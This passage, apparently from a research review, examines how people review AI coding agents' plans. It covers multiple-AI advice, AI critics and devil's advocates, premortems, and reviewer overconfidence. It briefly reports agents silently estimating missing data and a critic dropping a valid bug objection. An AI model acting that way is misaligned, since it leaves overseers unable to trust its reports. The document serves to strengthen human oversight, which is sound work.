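In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. If advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. These AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes, and people did not always follow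 the majority.

Agreement among the three AIs had a strong effect on people who had first given a different answer:

| Task and response | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income: moved to a correct majority | 90% | 46% |
| Income: resisted a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: moved to a correct majority | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: resisted a wrong majority | 42% | 75% |
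| Dating: moved to a correct majority | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: resisted a wrong majority | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more willing to keep a correct answer, but also to keep a wrong one. With five AIs, people still improved on their first answers when the split was four to one, but not when it was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think the nearly even split confused people.

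Richer advice from a single AI can have the same effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that broke an AI's advice down by type of input and added explanations. The share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. It rose because people followed the AI more often; they became no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have done better than every group.

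All of these experiments offered only two answers, so a second adviser could disagree but could never introduce a new option. A second plan can show the developer an index she had not thought of, but the experiments did not test that benefit. They do suggest that she can't tell which plan is right from disagreement alone. They also suggest that she should be careful when several agents all propose a cache, because unanimous advice is persuasive even when it is wrong.

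### Setting two models against each other

Some developers already use a second model to examine a plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. One developer on Reddit has two models write plans from similar prompts and borrow good ideas from each other. The model with the better plan then merges the two plans, and the other model checks the result. Another developer has Claude write a plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise it until the two agree.

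The two arrangements differ in how independent the plans are. In the first, each model diagnoses the problem before it sees the other's answer, so one could propose a cache and the other an index. In the second, Codex starts from Claude's plan. It may find the missing refunds, but it has less reason to question the cache.

Both arrangements also end with a single plan. If one model proposed an index and the other a cache, the merged plan might include both, or leave out the index with no record that it was an option. The developer would learn more by reading the two original plans, or at least a short note on how they differ, before anyone merges them.

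The developers reported that disagreement between models exposes gaps and weak assumptions. Park and colleagues did not measure whether the final plans were better. They also chose the threads that were most informative about supervising agents, so the practice may be less common than it appears in their study.

### Asking why the agent did not choose something else

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this and not that?" The developer might ask why the plan adds a cache and not an index. The agent can give a reason, or it can draw up the best plan that uses an index and compare the two. The comparison is more useful because she can check whether the index plan is slower or harder to maintain, whereas a reason on its own may only be a good defence of a choice the agent has already made.

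Pilots could ask a similar question with the route finder in the storm experiment. A pilot who wondered why the computer had routed the flight east could relax the limits on turbulence and rain and see the western route. Some pilots in the on-request group still went east, so having the tool did not ensure that people used it well.

The developer can ask about the index in one sentence, but she has to think of it first, so the question helps her examine an alternative more than find one. To find one she hasn't thought of, she can ask which approach the agent ranked second and what would have to change for it to rank first.

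### Questions that come before the plan

An agent can also expose a choice by asking about it before writing a plan. Park and colleagues read threads by developers, some of whom use a command called "/grill-me", which makes the agent interview them until it has no more questions. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, the agent's questions prompted far more new requirements than seeing the plan did.

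A question can widen the search if it doesn't assume a particular approach. "Which caching service do you prefer?" assumes a cache, so it only helps the developer choose among caching services. "Is it acceptable for customers to see an order status that is five minutes old?" leaves the approach open, and a "no" counts against most caching plans. The developer can answer this without knowing about caches or indexes, because it concerns her customers.

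Questions take time, and the agent decides what to ask, so if it never considers a database index, its questions are unlikely to lead to one. Developers can also set limits without being asked. One developer in the Reddit threads tells agents explicitly what not to start, rewrite or change. Such limits keep the work under control, but a developer who habitually writes "do not touch the database" would also rule out the index.

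Agents also have to notice that something is missing before they can ask about it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects, Ambig-SWE and Ask or Assume, that study how coding agents spot gaps in a task description and ask for clarification.

### Choices that never reach the reviewer

Many choices never appear as a question or a step. The step "Store each customer's order list" does not tell the developer whether cancelled orders count, and the agent will decide that while writing the code. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan compresses some of his intent, that the agent guesses other parts, and that he can see this only when he reviews the result.

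Sun and colleagues tested whether other AI models could find such choices and point them out to the user. Their benchmark for software projects has three parts:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a task description but leaves the finished code as it was. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer mentions.
- *SilentSwap* changes five documented behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests do not detect.
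- *FeedbackTrace* uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model sees only what happened before the objection.

One of their examples of a silent change is an evaluation that should count only exact matches but now accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs and produces a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

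Sun and colleagues tested eight models, with and without a method that groups the evidence for each choice and links related activities. The method improved most results, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three FeedbackTrace measures, so current models would be unreliable as the only safeguard. The task may be even harder than these scores suggest, because FeedbackTrace includes only choices that a user noticed and complained about. The benchmark tests models, and the researchers offer only five illustrative cases of how their method could help people.

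A short list of the agent's assumptions would probably help a plan's reviewer more than extra technical steps. If the agent writes "I assumed that orders can be up to an hour out of date", the developer can reject that assumption at once. But an agent cannot list an assumption it has not recognised, so she still has to check the finished code for unexpected choices.

### What lies outside the displayed set

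The main objection to showing several plans is that reviewers may choose among them without considering others. Layton and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal, warning that pilots might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggested route was poor.

Case 3 provides some support, because several pilots considered only the two routes on the screen. They ruled out the western one and accepted the computer's eastern one. In Case 4, a display of the best routes north and south of the storm would have left out a third kind of route, over the storm. Three of the 30 pilots flew over it by keeping to their original route.

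In the Hamburg diversion, by contrast, pilots who got only recommendations still thought of other airports themselves, so the displayed options did not stop them from searching. Most still chose Hanover, but their mistake was in judging the options, so a longer list might not have helped.

Neither experiment compared showing one plan with showing several from different classes. The experiments on second opinions can't show which is better either, because only two answers were possible in them. Fixating on a cache, an index and a shorter page is probably less harmful than fixating on a cache alone. But a reviewer who sees three plans may wrongly assume they cover every option, while seeing only one gives the reviewer a reason to wonder what else is possible.

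An interface could make the gap visible by leaving a space for the reviewer's own approach or by listing the approaches the agent rejected. It could also help her search for alternatives without proposing any. Layton and colleagues suggested a map on which the pilot could set a limit, such as light turbulence, and the computer would dim every stretch of route that exceeded it. The pilot would still choose his own route from what was left. For the slow page, the agent could first show how many of the eight seconds go to querying the database, getting the courier's delivery statuses and drawing the page. If the database takes seven of them, adding an index is a fairly obvious idea, even though the agent has not suggested it.

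## Comparing the plan with its alternatives

In Case 3 of the storm experiment by Layton and colleagues, several pilots rejected a western route because of its turbulence and accepted the computer's eastern route. They apparently didn't consider whether the storms on either side of the eastern route might merge.

The web shop developer could do the same. She considers showing ten orders at a time instead of adding a cache, but remembers that some customers like to scroll through everything and drops the idea. The caching plan could also annoy customers by showing them out-of-date orders, but she doesn't consider that, and she approves the plan because it is the only one left.

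### Ruling out plans one requirement at a time

In a 1972 paper, the psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of choice *elimination by aspects*. A person picks an important feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein give the example of someone looking for a home who first rules out anything more than 30 minutes from work, then anything over $1,500 a month, then anything with fewer than two bedrooms.

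In Tversky's mathematical version, the next feature is picked at random, and features with more weight are more likely to come up. When only two options are left, this gives the same formula as an earlier model by Frank Restle, which Indiana University's *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, describes:

chance of choosing A = (weight of what only A offers) / (weight of what only A offers + weight of what only B offers)

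If "quick to build" has a weight of 3 and "unlikely to fail" has a weight of 1, a quick but risky plan is chosen over a slow but safe one 75% of the time. The formula ignores how risky the quick plan is, because a plan that fails one time in five and one that fails half the time both lack the feature "unlikely to fail".

Elimination is a good way to cut 20 plans down to three, and it suits firm limits such as legal requirements. It works badly when the limit is only a preference, because a preferred maximum of 20 hours then rules out a 21-hour plan whatever its other merits. Thaler and Sunstein note that people can stop eliminating once the set is small and weigh the finalists, letting strengths in one respect make up for weaknesses in another. A reviewer who eliminates until only the AI's plan is left never weighs it against other finalists in this way.

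Who chooses the requirements also matters. Tversky described a television advertisement for a computer school in which the announcer put some two dozen eggs and a walnut on a table, with the walnut representing the advertiser's school and the eggs representing the others in the area. The announcer asked which schools offered one facility after another, each time removing the eggs for schools that didn't, until only the walnut was left. Each question was reasonable, but the advertiser had picked them all. An agent listing reasons for its own plan can easily do the same, which is another reason for the reviewer to write down her constraints first.

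### A cheap plan and a safe one

An invented example shows what elimination can miss. The web shop has to move its order records to a new format, and the agent proposes Plan A, which converts everything in one night. It takes 10 hours of work and has a 15% chance of damaging records, which would take 200 hours to repair. The developer thinks of Plan B, which keeps the old and new records side by side for a week and compares them. It takes 25 hours and has a 2% chance of the same damage.

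expected cost = hours of work + chance of failure × hours to repair

- Plan A: 10 + 0.15 × 200 = 40 hours
- Plan B: 25 + 0.02 × 200 = 29 hours

If the developer starts with a rule that no plan may take more than 20 hours, she removes B and approves A by default, although A takes 11 hours longer on average. A rule that no plan may have more than a 5% chance of failure would remove A instead. Applying both rules would rule out both plans, so she would have to relax a rule or look for a third plan.

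She could also ask how far each estimate would have to change, on its own, for the two plans to cost the same:

| Estimate | Current value | Value at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of failure | 15% | 9.5% |
| B's chance of failure | 2% | 7.5% |
| Work on A | 10 hours | None: A costs more even with no work |
| Work on B | 25 hours | 36 hours |
| Repair after a failure | 200 hours | About 115 hours |

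She can stop worrying about how long A takes to build. If she has repaired damaged records before, she also has a fair idea of the repair time. A's chance of failure is the estimate that matters most, because it is largely a guess and the decision changes if the true figure is below 9.5%. She should spend the rest of the review checking that number, for example by converting a copy of last month's orders and counting the damaged records.

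The example also shows how long that test can take and still be worth running. Suppose A's true chance of failure is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and the test would reveal which. At 5%, A takes 20 hours on average, so she would choose it. At 25%, A takes 60 hours on average, so she would choose B, which takes 29. Her time therefore averages 24.5 hours with the test, not counting the test itself, compared with 29 if she chooses B without testing, so the test is worth running if it takes less than 4.5 hours.

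Expected cost leaves some things out. A shop that could not survive a 200-hour repair should prefer B even when the averages are equal. If the old system shuts down in 20 hours, B really is impossible. The calculation is still useful because the reviewer has to answer the same questions about both plans.

### Considering the opposite

People can also learn to apply the same standard without any arithmetic. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing and end up more certain of their view. Telling one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. The researchers told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's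 methods the same way if it had found the opposite. This group did not favour the study that agreed with them.

In a second experiment, people had to find out whether someone had a particular personality trait, such as being outgoing. People in this position tend to ask questions that invite a yes. Asking them to consider the opposite again reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair.

The reviewer writes down her objection to the alternative and asks whether she would accept the AI's plan if it had the same defect. She then looks for the worst defect in the AI's plan and asks whether she would accept an alternative that had it. Following these steps would have required the pilots who rejected the western route for its turbulence to name the main danger of the eastern one.

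The method also reduces anchoring, including among experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price for it. Hearing the price biased their estimates towards it, but much less if they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong. The participants were estimating a single number, so the result does not establish that arguing against a plan would lead someone to a different kind of plan.

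### Considering an alternative

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) had people explain why an event might turn out one way, and then judge how likely that outcome was. Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, but this bias shrank when people also explained a second outcome. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. This matters for reviewing plans because the opposite of "use a cache" is only "don't use a cache", which does not give the developer a plan.

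That condition matters when an agent adds plans as filler. By Hirt and Markman's account, showing a developer two implausible plans alongside a caching plan would do little to make her reconsider the caching plan. She could instead take one plausible rival, such as the index, and explain in two sentences how it could turn out better.

Asking people for more alternatives can increase the bias it is meant to reduce. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that its outcome was predictable all along. They asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias. Listing ten is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have turned out any other way.

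A reviewer who must list ten alternatives before approving a plan might similarly give up after four and decide that the AI's plan must be the best. An interface that requires alternatives should therefore ask for only one or two. The effect may not occur when an agent writes the list, since the reviewer would not feel the difficulty of thinking of alternatives, but Sanna and colleagues tested only people who came up with their own.

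### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, described the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007):

1. The team reads the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has been carried out and was a disaster.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, without talking.
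4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project's manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Having people write before they talk stops the first speaker from setting the topic, and nobody looks disloyal for criticising the plan because the leader has already declared it a failure.

*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which Klein cited, found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete happenings in them, when they treated an event as certain. Whether they placed the event in the past or the future made little difference. So the useful instruction is probably "it failed" rather than "it might fail", and the imaginary look back matters less. The paper is often quoted as proof that imagining a failure in the past makes people better at predicting its causes, but the researchers did not check whether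 the reasons people gave came true.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people reviewed a whole plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have chosen a better plan.

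A premortem also covers only one plan at a time. If the developer does one for Plan B and not for Plan A, she will list only B's problems and repeat the pilots' mistake. She should do one for each plan and spend the same few minutes on both. For Plan A, the list might include damaged records, a conversion that is still running when customers wake up, and refunds in a forgotten old format. She can also test these possibilities when she estimates A's chance of failure.

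### Sorting evidence by whether it separates the options

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, then checks row by row how well each piece of evidence fits every explanation. The analyst removes evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming one, and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports how likely the other explanations still are, and says what future evidence would change the conclusion.

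For plans, the method fits the diagnosis best. The developer's table for the slow order page might look like this:

| Evidence | Database search is slow | Courier's delivery statuses are slow | Page draws too many orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page takes eight seconds | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A customer with two orders waits as long as one with 200 | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| The page is still slow with delivery statuses turned off | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |

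The first row is the reason for the review, but it doesn't help show which explanation is right. The other two rows suggest that the database search is the cause, which favors a plan that speeds it up. If she had started from the caching plan, she would have found that all three rows fit it, because a cache can hide almost any kind of slowness.

Trials of the method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first explanation, but only among those without experience in intelligence work. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its conclusions.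 *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts worked. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, the evidence on bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent.

Analysts in these trials were given the explanations to judge, so the trials could not test whether drawing up the table makes someone think of an explanation they would have missed, which may be its main use for a reviewer. But the trials are a good reason not to trust the table's total. The total counts every contradiction equally, even though one can be decisive and another can rest on a faulty measurement.

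### Evidence for and against each option

An AI could fill in such a table for the reviewer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the person picks an option to examine and the AI gives the evidence for and against it. The AI can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones beforehand, but it doesn't have to recommend one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", in which the AI gives an answer and explains why it is right.

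Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the AI calculated a weight:

weight of evidence = log [ (chance of this feature if the price is high) / (chance of this feature if it is not) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses are new and 20% of other houses are, being new has a weight of log 3 in favour of a high price. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, like the one in the first row of the developer's table.

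One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer. When the AI was wrong, the first group agreed with it 74% of the time and the second 53%. When the AI was right, the first group disagreed with it 18% of the time and the second 24%. The second group's confidence also matched its accuracy slightly better, and it took no longer than the first.

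However, the AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. These figures imply that simply showing the AI's answer would produce more correct choices if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time, even assuming that every avoided mistake became a correct answer.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used an AI that was right 75% of the time, and found no benefit. In his experiment, 375 people estimated whether each of four Germans earned more than the median. He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

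| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences in score were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person is a noisy measure, so the bottom row does not show that evaluative AI did harm. But people did take longer with it. Only 63% of the people who had to ask for evidence opened it in every round, and when they described their reasoning, they mentioned about half as many of the person's characteristics as people who worked alone. The researchers had hoped the design would make people think for themselves, but many seem to have let the AI sort the facts for them.

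Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence favoured a medium price. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the house's actual price was high. An agent that presents evidence for a cache and an index could mislead reviewers in the same way by leaving out one unfavourable measurement.

The evidence may help more when the person can check it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written sentences, and looked at 280 on which their fact-checking AI was unsure. People were right 69% of the time alone and 73% when they saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found. Seeing this evidence didn't make them less accurate when the AI would have been wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them less accurate when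 it was wrong. The benefit of the quotations disappeared later, once the pool of people had more practice.

In a plan, the equivalent of a quotation is a measurement or a line of code that the developer can look up. "The database search takes seven seconds" is useful if the agent also gives her the command that produced the number, because she can then check the claim. She has no way to check a claim like "An index would be more elegant."

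### Devil's advocates

A *devil's advocate* argues against a position, whether or not they believe the argument. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared an AI in this role with AIs in two other roles. Participants sorted 20 news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with the AI. The AI either recommended a category, gave evidence for and against all three, or, as devil's advocate, argued against the person's choice and pointed to another category.

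Without the AI, people were right about 80% of the time. With it, they did best with recommendations when the AI was right 90% of the time, and with evidence on all three categories when it was right 65% of the time. In the 65% case, the evidence version was significantly better only than the devil's advocate version. Each version had only about 23 people.

When people and the weaker AI had both started with a wrong answer, those who got evidence on every category or a devil's advocate did better than those who got recommendations. There were three categories, and to be right, people had to switch to one that neither they nor the AI had picked. This is the closest these experiments come to a developer who prefers a cache, reads an agent's plan for a different cache, and ends up with an index. However, all three categories were on the screen from the beginning, so people didn't have to think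 of a new option themselves.

The effect of objections also seems to depend on whose view they challenge. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI that was right 66% of the time. A chatbot that argued against the AI's advice and answered the group's replies helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. One that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect. People who worked with the most effective version rated their own performance lowest, although it was the highest.

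This suggests that a second agent should challenge the first agent's plan instead of the reviewer's opinion of it. In another experiment, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members felt less alone when a devil's advocate shared their doubts, but one of them said it was better to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

Chiang and colleagues cite older research in which dissent was most persuasive when the dissenter meant it. They hoped an AI critic might avoid this weakness, but it may not, because a reviewer who knows that the critic objects to every plan learns nothing from the fact that it objected to this one. The reviewer still has to judge the objection on its merits.

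### AI critics of plans

An *AI critic* looks for real faults and can conclude that there are none. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes code or a plan, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review before the first revises its work. The system solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for an agent working without review and 82% for a system with five agents.

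On 100 real code changes, the first version of the same system did worse than a single reviewer at finding the problems that human reviewers had found. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic dropped the objection. In another, the critic agreed with the reviewer's vague concerns and added another. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to state whether it was citing code against the review or only raising a concern, and required the reviewer to answer a concern with code. With these changes, the system rose from last to first among the methods they tested.

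When two models debate a plan until they agree, their agreement may mean only that one of them stopped objecting. The final version wouldn't show this, so a developer reviewing it needs to see the objections the critic dropped as well as those that were accepted. Qiu and Gill didn't test human reviewers, and their experiments covered only code and code reviews, though the system also accepts plans.

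### A wider search or a second authority

A critic given only a plan will mainly find faults in that plan. Once the agent has fixed them, the developer may trust the plan more without having considered any alternatives. To help her consider them, the critic has to propose another plan. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes similar instructions for an AI that helps groups choose a job applicant. The AI names the group's favourite, picks another candidate who could compete, and gives strong reasons for choosing that person in at most 75 words.

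Some evidence suggests that people follow a critic much as they follow a recommendation. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a research paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Three of the four thought the process had improved their work. The one who went back to the paper itself worried that the critique could be biased. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it. Four people are far too few to measure an effect, and the original ratings may have been the unreliable ones. But a shared critique could plausibly make ratings more alike, because it draws everyone's attention to the same issues.

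Two AI critics that take opposite sides may not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues also gave some people two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This neither helped nor hurt them compared with working alone, and the researchers suspect people may have ignored both. They also note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find faults in AI answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

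*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. An AI correctly answered 46% of a set of maths questions from China's university entrance exam. People who criticised its answers got 53% right, and people who judged criticisms of those answers got 56%. So people can sometimes correct an AI's answers when asked to criticise them, and correct the criticisms when asked to judge those. However, exam questions have one right answer, so the result is weak evidence of whether criticism leads people to a better plan.

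The evidence gives the developer some reason to read the plan and note her own doubts before she reads a critic's, for the same reasons that favour cognitive forcing. It also favours a critic that names one serious rival, tests both plans for the same defects, and points to code or measurements that she can look up. The critic should leave out a verdict or an overall score, since those are the easiest parts to follow without thinking. For the order records, a useful critic would say that the choice between A and B depends on whether more than 9.5% of one-night conversions would fail, and would offer to run one on a copy of the records.

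## How sure reviewers are and how often they are right

After comparing the one-night conversion of the order records with the slower plan, the developer has to decide whether she is sure enough to approve one of them. If she is too sure, she will skip the test run that could have changed her mind.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose she keeps a record of 20 plans. Before approving each one, she writes down how sure she is that it will work, and a month later she notes whether it did. Her confidence averages 85%, but only 13 of the 20 plans worked, which is 65%. The difference is her *calibration gap*:

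calibration gap = average confidence − share of judgements that were right = 85% − 65% = 20 points

A reviewer is overconfident by 20 points if her average confidence is 20 percentage points higher than the share of her judgments that are correct. If her confidence is lower than that share, she is underconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson describe the same measure for quiz questions, and they warn of serious methodological problems in research on overconfidence.

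The gap is an average, so she can't use it to decide which plans to check again. If she had been 65% sure of every plan, her gap would be zero, but her confidence would not have helped her pick out the seven that failed. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

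Her record also covers only whether each plan worked. A caching plan that makes the page fast counts as a success even if a one-line index would have made it just as fast. To find out whether she is overconfident about alternatives, she would have to write down how sure she is that no better plan exists, and someone would then have to look for one.

### Confidence in the AI, in the plan and in one's own review

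A reviewer may trust the AI because its plans are usually sound, or trust this particular plan, or trust herself to notice a fault. These beliefs affect each other. Let *p* be the share of the AI's plans that are sound and *d* the share of flawed plans in which she would notice the flaw. If she never objects to a sound plan, then after a review that finds nothing wrong:

chance that the plan is sound = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

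Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that 80% of an AI's plans are sound, and also believes that she notices 90% of flaws. She should then be 98% sure that a plan is sound if it passes her review. But if she notices only half of the flaws, the plan has only an 89% chance of being sound, so a hidden flaw is more than four times as likely as she thinks.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people about the AI and about themselves separately. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Afterwards they estimated three scores:

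| Score out of 20 | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on its own | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Themselves with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Themselves without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 (from an earlier study of other people) |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by four problems and their joint score with it by three and a half, a calibration gap of about 18 points. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, with an AUC of 0.62 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Many had little basis for judging whether an answer was right, since 145 of the 246 described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research, reports that most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per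 question.

The second study does not support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. Among its 452 participants, those with ChatGPT overestimated their score by 3.8 problems and those without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. A statistical model of the first study did show a stronger bias with AI, but it compared participants from two separate studies. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so the same estimates could then be too low.

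One result is uncomfortable for developers. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more, although the correlation was only 0.21.

### When confidence ends the search

Overconfidence can make a short search for alternatives look sensible. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that no simpler fix exists, but is right in only 60% of such cases. If a simpler fix would save her eight hours and she would certainly find it by looking, she would estimate that looking is worth 5% of eight hours, or 24 minutes. It is actually worth 40% of eight hours, or more than three hours.

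The clearest evidence that confidence affects searching comes from doctors working without AI. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors received each case in stages, from the patient's history to the test results, and recorded their diagnoses and confidence after each stage. They correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read those ratings as percentages, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 percentage points to 58.

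More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. The doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong*, an account of the study by the medical insurer CRICO, notes that they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations. They needed further information most on those cases, and their confidence was a poor guide to when they needed it.

The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is less informative on the harder cases. When almost everyone gets a case wrong, nearly any level of confidence is too high, and a doctor who gives a rating of 6 out of 10 does not necessarily expect to be right 60% of the time. The link between confidence and tests is also a correlation, so the study does not establish that lowering doctors' confidence would make them search more.

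Other medical studies found similarly weak links between confidence and accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital residents wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

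People can keep looking for information after seeing early suggestions. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* compared physicians who got such suggestions with physicians who did not. Certainty about the first diagnosis was 6.1 in both groups, and both asked for about as much further information (4.4 items with suggestions and 4.2 without). However, the suggestions gave physicians several possible diagnoses, whereas a coding agent usually presents one finished plan.

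### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

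The second study asked people to judge answers that the agent had already produced, using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Similarly, people in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted plausible plans whether or not they were sound.

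For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
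| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught as many errors with the new display as with the old one, and they caught them faster. They also made two more correct judgements with the new display because they stopped rejecting good answers. These counts follow from the percentages and averages the researchers reported.

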